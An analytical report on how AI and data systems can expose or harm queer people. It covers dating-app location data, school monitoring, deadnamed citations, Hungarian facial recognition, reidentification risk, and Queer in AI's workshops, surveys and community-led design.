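In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that the priest serving as general secretary of the US bishops' conference had used Grindr, a gay dating app, and visited gay bars. He resigned shortly before the article appeared. The site had obtained commercially available app data that identified phones by code, not name. Its journalists found a phone that appeared repeatedly at the priest's office, his residence and his relatives' homes, and traced where else it had been over three years. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that a group of Catholics in Denver had spent at least $4 million on such data and passed information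 about priests to bishops. Matching a phone to a few known addresses requires no AI, and the exposure began when an app shared its users' locations with the advertising industry.

The other dating-app cases were equally low-tech. During the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, people on TikTok outed athletes by using Grindr's location search to browse profiles in the Olympic Village. Police in Egypt have used the app to find and arrest gay men. *"All This Terror Because of a Photo"* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) documented 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan entrapped people through Grindr or Facebook, typically by posing as possible dates. Tomasev and colleagues warned in 2021 that language models could replace the scripted chatbots then used for such deception, which people could usually recognize after a while. Today's models can hold a far more convincing conversation.

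School monitoring software uses AI to scan students' writing for signs of suicide or violence. In 2025, *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press investigated one such product, Gaggle, in Vancouver, Washington. Gaggle uses machine learning to select worrying passages, and its staff review them before alerting the school. The reporters found that these alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials, after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. The school district also exposed students' writing without any AI when it accidentally released almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a records request.

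In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. Several students may have been describing the same person, so the share who were outed themselves could be much smaller.

### Old names in citations

A researcher who changes their name during a gender transition leaves the old one on earlier papers. Anyone who cites those papers under the old name deadnames the researcher and may out them. Ovalle and colleagues report that search engines can keep showing outdated names long after a publisher has corrected them, and that people citing papers often reuse old bibliography files.

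Queer in AI built a tool to catch such errors. It reads a paper's PDF, looks up each cited title in online databases and asks for a correction if the authors' names differ. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language technology researchers, has built the tool into its checks on final versions of papers. The tool doesn't need a list of transgender researchers, because it only compares two lists of authors. It also catches missing co-authors, so a warning does not in itself mark anyone as transgender. It can't correct a name that the databases still have wrong.

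### Facial recognition at Pride in Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a ban aimed at Pride marches. It prohibits gatherings that break the country's law against depicting homosexuality or gender change to minors. People who attend risk a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, and the police may use facial recognition to identify them. The software compares a picture taken at the march with official identity photographs. A match would give the police a record that a named person attended a Pride march, although the software does not guess anyone's orientation from their face.

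More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, after the mayor declared the march a city event. In July the police said they would not pursue participants. In January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor over the march, and the ban and the facial recognition power were still in force. The march is therefore evidence of a legal threat, but not of fines based on face matches.

### Three facts that can identify a person

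Removing names from a dataset offers less protection than it seems to. Ashwin and colleagues cite a study from 2000 by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who estimated that 87% of Americans, 216 million of 248 million, were probably unique in their combination of five-digit postcode, gender and date of birth. Anyone with a list that links those three facts to names, such as a voter roll, could attach names to the records. Philippe Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 63% from the 2000 census.

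A simple model shows why the number is so high. Suppose a postcode has n residents, spread evenly over m combinations of gender and birth date. The chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

P(unique) = (1 − 1/m)^(n−1)

With two genders and 80 years of birth dates, m is 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400. The formula gives 84% for a postcode of 10,000 people and 60% for one of 30,000.

For queer people the risk can be much greater. Suppose the publisher replaces full birth dates with birth years. The 10,000 residents include about 5,000 men, or roughly 60 for each year, so hardly any man is unique. Now suppose the data also list ten non-binary people, born over a span of 20 years. The additional gender label makes the data more accurate, but it also makes these people easier to find, because each has a (19/20)^9, or 63%, chance of being the only non-binary person listed for their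 birth year.

Ashwin and colleagues warn that technical protections can't stop every attack. Under k-anonymity, each combination of identifying facts must belong to at least k people. This fails if everyone in the group shares the secret. If a neighbor knows that a man's record is one of five matching records, all marked "gay", the neighbor learns his orientation. Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee mathematically that any one person's data can change the published result only slightly, but the noise distorts results most for small groups. Ashwin and colleagues also point out that an attacker can sometimes work out from a trained model whether a person's record was in its training data, which outs that person if the dataset contains only queer people.

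### Collecting data without exposing people

Collecting more data on queer people to make AI fairer can therefore expose them to employers, relatives or the police. Without that data, however, failures that affect them remain hard to detect, as with the unknown removal rates on social media. Ashwin and colleagues doubt that artificial records would solve this problem, because they could reproduce Western stereotypes and governments could still use them to build tools that claim to detect queer people.

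Queer in AI objects to collecting such data without consent or safeguards, but it does not oppose all collection. It has pressed the US National Science Foundation to ask about sexual orientation and gender identity in its surveys of scientists, and has offered advice on protecting the answers.

Queer in AI's own community survey shows what data practices it considers acceptable. Respondents can remain anonymous and skip questions. Organizers keep the answers on a separate drive that only a few of them can open, and respondents can ask them to delete their information. The group publishes totals but never individual answers, even with details removed, and it gives no exact count for categories of three or fewer people. In the 2021–2022 results, for example, "Central Asian" appears only as "≤ 3".

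The safeguards have gaps. The survey runs on Google Forms, so respondents must also trust Google, whose sponsorship the group dropped in 2021 over ethical concerns. Readers who know the total can sometimes work out a hidden small count by subtracting the other categories, although this is harder where respondents can choose several answers. Hiding small counts also means readers cannot learn from the published tables whether people in the smallest groups are faring worse than everyone else.

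## Workshop and survey evidence for queer-led design

### The case for taking part from the start

Companies often repair a deployed system only after it has harmed people, as when Meta restored the couple's photographs and Jigsaw rebalanced its training data. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin and colleagues argue that a system whose designers ignored queer people will "inevitably" keep harming them after such a repair. They conclude that queer people must take part at every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished product, and that communities must have the power to "change or stop harmful development". Developers should tell participants how a system might use their data and affect them before asking for consent, and should pay them for their work.

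Ashwin and colleagues don't trust companies to check their own systems. In 2015 Google's software labeled Black people as gorillas, and six years later Facebook's labeled videos of Black men as "primates". The researchers therefore want outsiders to test systems continually, using standard documents in which developers describe their datasets and models. The testers need independent funding, because companies often pay the groups that monitor them.

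"Inevitably" is too strong, since Jigsaw's late repair reduced the bias. The argument is stronger for faults that a late repair cannot fix, such as a gender classifier with only two labels. Early participation can also fail. Ashwin and colleagues cite computing projects in rural India that used participatory design and still deepened inequality, because caste and gender affected who could use the technology.

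They make four design recommendations:

- Build privacy around the needs of queer and especially trans users, who should choose what to share and be able to delete it. Leave gender out unless users have agreed to a specific purpose.
- Add features for queer purposes, such as support for trans healthcare or information about how safe an unfamiliar place is.
- Create AI personas that represent and affirm users' genders, and let users decide the persona's gender and the pronouns it uses for them.
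- Develop these features with users from the beginning, instead of asking for opinions on a finished design.

Privacy comes first because the other improvements can be dangerous without it. A trans teenager may confide in an assistant that uses the right pronouns, while the company behind it stores the conversation and shares it with the state. Ashwin and colleagues warn that "representation without privacy is a surveillance trap". They doubt that companies built on collecting data will ever give users real control, and they prefer user-owned cooperatives.

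### The bias bounty workshop

In 2021 Twitter held a bias bounty on the software it used to crop photographs. Some members of Queer in AI took part and were disappointed that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. The next year Queer in AI ran a workshop at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Dennler and colleagues expected participants to write better scoring rules, but the participants ended up discussing whether companies should run bounties at all.

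The workshop had two three-hour sessions, one online and one in person, with nine teams of about three to five people. The three online teams revised an existing list of AI harms. The six in-person teams each chose an AI system and started from the harms it might cause. An organizer sat with every team. The researchers then collected the notes participants had agreed to share, coded them separately and sorted the codes into themes until everyone agreed.

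| What teams discussed | Teams (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms that misrepresent people's identities | 7 |
| Risks of using AI systems or joining a bounty | 6 |
| Data collection that excludes queer people | 5 |
| Censorship | 4 |
| Majority norms built into systems and bounties | 4 |
| Misunderstood social context | 3 |
| Whether bounties work | 3 |
| Whether people without technical training can join | 3 |
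| Unfair allocation of resources | 2 |
| Ownership, incentives and responsibility | 2 |
| How to run a bounty | 2 |

Some of the risks come from the bounty itself. A person who reports a harm may have to reveal that they are queer, and searching for bias means looking at abuse. One team asked whether bounties are exploitative, since people have to experience the bias to report it.

The teams that discussed ownership thought companies had little reason to audit thoroughly, because audits cost money and may create legal risk, and queer users are too few to affect revenue much. Companies also control the data, and one team asked how participants could know that nobody had rigged it. Another suggested that local youth centers look after the data while companies provide "tooling, not governance".

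Workshop participants wanted the power to veto a system because people in a bounty only look for faults in something that somebody has already decided to build. Sometimes, as one team put it, the answer is "you should not be doing this". Participants imagined a coalition of researchers and affected communities that could reject a system entirely. One team doubted that community ownership would be enough and asked whether a community-run bounty would just reproduce the same power structures.

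Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them. The workshop doesn't establish this, because nobody compared a community-owned bounty with a company's. Dennler and colleagues also write that "many participants" questioned ownership, but they counted only two teams that discussed it. The figures in the table show what came up in conversation and don't measure how common or severe each harm is. The organizers had given participants articles on misgendering, erasure and outing, which may help explain why misrepresentation came up so often.

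Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved was attending an academic conference, spoke English and knew enough about technology to examine AI systems. The organizers also analyzed the results. They argue that belonging to the same community as the participants helped people talk about painful experiences. This is plausible, but researchers with no stake in the argument might have found different themes.

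### A second workshop, on audits

Queer in AI tried a more structured method in 2025 at EurIPS, a European AI conference. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer participants in four groups. Each group had 30 minutes to examine one type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide, an image moderation filter, or the labeling of hateful posts to train such filters. The groups sorted harms into four categories devised for children's risks online: what a system shows people, how it leads them to behave, whom it connects them with and what terms they must accept.

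The group studying data labeling pointed out that queer workers in countries that criminalize homosexuality can't report the abuse they face at work without risking prosecution. An auditor who looked only at the filter's error rates would miss this.

All four groups traced harms back to how the problem was defined and how the data was collected, which fits the argument for early participation. However, the worksheet included questions about these stages, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?", and Pranav and colleagues accept that it may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They call the workshop a proof of concept and did not compare its results with an audit by other people, so they cannot show that queer auditors find harms that others miss.

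### Queer in AI as a test of its own method

Ovalle and colleagues present Queer in AI as an example of community-led participation. In its 2021–2022 survey of 252 people, 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to becoming an AI practitioner, and 74% named a lack of role models. On a five-point scale, members' average rating of how welcome they felt at AI conferences was 3.38, and attendees' average rating of Queer in AI's workshops was 4.16. The workshops seem to suit the people who attend, but the organization recruited respondents through its own Slack, events and website, so people who had tried it and left were probably less likely to answer.

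Some groups were also underrepresented in the survey. Of the respondents, 127 described themselves as Caucasian and 13 as Black, and 89 as gay and 30 as lesbian. The organization admits that it has a Western and English-language tilt, and this limits whose experience it can draw on. So does its reliance on volunteers, who need spare time and an income from elsewhere. In a separate survey of organizers, 70% said they did not have enough time. Some past organizers described exhaustion and anxiety, which Ovalle and colleagues say affect disabled and neurodivergent members most.

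Dennler and colleagues suggest running community-owned bounties as mutual aid, with participants motivated by the benefit to their community, because outside funders may have their own goals. That would protect a bounty's independence, but it could also exclude people who can't afford to work without pay.

Queer in AI itself received $78,000 in corporate sponsorship in 2022, including $20,000 each from Microsoft, Apple and DeepMind, and spent $100,658. Sponsors could recruit at its events and see the résumés of members who had agreed to share them. Ovalle and colleagues concede that this money may raise doubts about the group's independence, and describe some sponsors as complicit in oppression.

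In 2021, Queer in AI dropped Google as a sponsor, giving up $20,000 a year. It made the decision jointly with Black in AI, a similar organization for Black researchers. Queer in AI's accounts still list Google's DeepMind as a sponsor in 2021 and 2022, so the break appears incomplete. The group began 2022 with $174,021 left over from the year before, enough to cover more than a year and a half of spending at that year's rate, so it could have survived the loss of a sponsor for a while.

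Queer in AI has changed how AI conferences treat queer researchers. It helped NeurIPS, ICML and others rewrite the gender questions on their registration forms. With the Name Change Policy Working Group, it helped establish the procedures that most AI venues now use to correct authors' names on old papers. Some conferences resisted until Queer in AI threatened to withdraw its events, which gave it more leverage than a company's invited advisers usually have. Its guide to running queer-friendly conferences has had less effect, and Ovalle and colleagues describe its adoption as "relatively modest".

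The clearest benefits come from a program that pays the costs of applying to graduate school. By early 2023 it had helped 160 people. Of the 46 who answered a feedback survey, most said the money let them apply to more programs, about six more on average. These gains for queer researchers may change who builds AI over time, but they don't show whether deployed AI systems now do queer people less harm.

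### Consultation without power

Companies can also engage in participation-washing, which means consulting a community for the sake of appearances, or taking its unpaid work, without giving it real power. Ashwin and colleagues borrow their safeguards from Mona Sloane and colleagues, who propose paying participants, being open about how a project involves them, and keeping a record of harms so that people on later projects can learn from them. Payment and openness make participation fairer, but a company can still ignore a well-paid panel's advice, which is why the power to stop a project matters so much to Queer in AI.

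A veto raises the problem of who would use it. Queer in AI faced a similar problem in 2022, when the organizers of EMNLP, a language technology conference held that year in Abu Dhabi, asked the group to approve safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not think it should speak for the entire queer community.

In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Most of the researchers belong to Queer in AI, but they recruited respondents through a paid survey platform to reach people beyond AI conferences. Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because the comparison group was so small, and its credible interval runs from 18.6 points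 less likely to 0.5 points more likely.

Transgender respondents felt much less positive about chatbots than other respondents. Yet some LGBTQ+ respondents thought a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. The therapy group in the EurIPS workshop said that access to a chatbot may outweigh its harms where an affirming therapist is unavailable or unsafe to see. A queer panel that vetoed such a product would protect some queer people but take away a source of help from others. Ovalle and colleagues accept that no single community can include everyone and recommend several initiatives with different structures. This would bring in more views, but it doesn't settle what happens when one group wants to stop a system and another wants to use it.

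### Working with companies or refusing

Ashwin and colleagues refuse to help design sexuality detectors. Ovalle and colleagues go further and question whether marginalized communities should work at all with makers of harmful AI who put profit before safety. The argument for refusing is that inclusion can make a harmful system more effective. For example, a face recognition program that works equally well on everyone helps the police watch everyone. But people who refuse have less say over systems that others will build and use anyway.

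Some queer artists work with generative AI, and others refuse to use it. In the workshops behind *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), artists used GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 and found ways around the models' conventional assumptions. The researchers concluded that there should be many models, each built around a community's values. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. Eight never used generative AI; nine disliked it and two liked it. Many saw art as something made with and for other people, and thought generative AI worked against that.

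Communities can also resist a system from outside, without its owner's permission. Ashwin and colleagues suggest flooding databases with false profiles so that real queer users are harder to find. The *Common Ground* workshop, which TISL Lab announced for FAccT in June 2026, was designed to collect such tactics. Researchers, community members and advocates were to discuss how queer people already respond to harmful moderation and recommendations, and what stops others from using the same methods. The organizers planned a public collection of tactics and a joint position paper, but someone would still have to test the tactics to learn which ones work.

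### Projects with measured results

The strongest evidence for queer-led design would come from projects that measured a system's harm before and after queer people changed it. Such projects are hard to find in language technology. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers on queer people and language technology and found that very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods. Only three of the 15 papers on detecting hate speech and toxicity did. Several of the reviewers belong to Queer in AI. One person classified each paper, but a second check of 11 papers produced about 90% agreement.

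The review describes a few projects that come close to queer-led design. For WinoQueer, a test of bias in language models, Virginia Felkner and colleagues used contributions from queer people to write pairs of sentences such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A model shows bias if it tends to assign a higher probability to the first kind. Felkner's team reduced the measured bias somewhat by training models further on text by or about queer people, and posts by community members worked better than news reports. This is some of the best evidence that queer people's contributions can improve a model, but it comes from a benchmark rather than a product in use.

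Other teams have built synthetic voices from recordings of trans and non-binary speakers and asked non-binary people to judge them. These judgments can show whether a voice sounds right to the people it is meant for, but not whether a voice assistant using it would treat them better. A public chatbot on Facebook Messenger offered queer youth information about HIV, drawing its answers from about 3,000 vetted question-and-answer pairs. According to Weber and colleagues, its developers did not analyze whether it reached queer youth.
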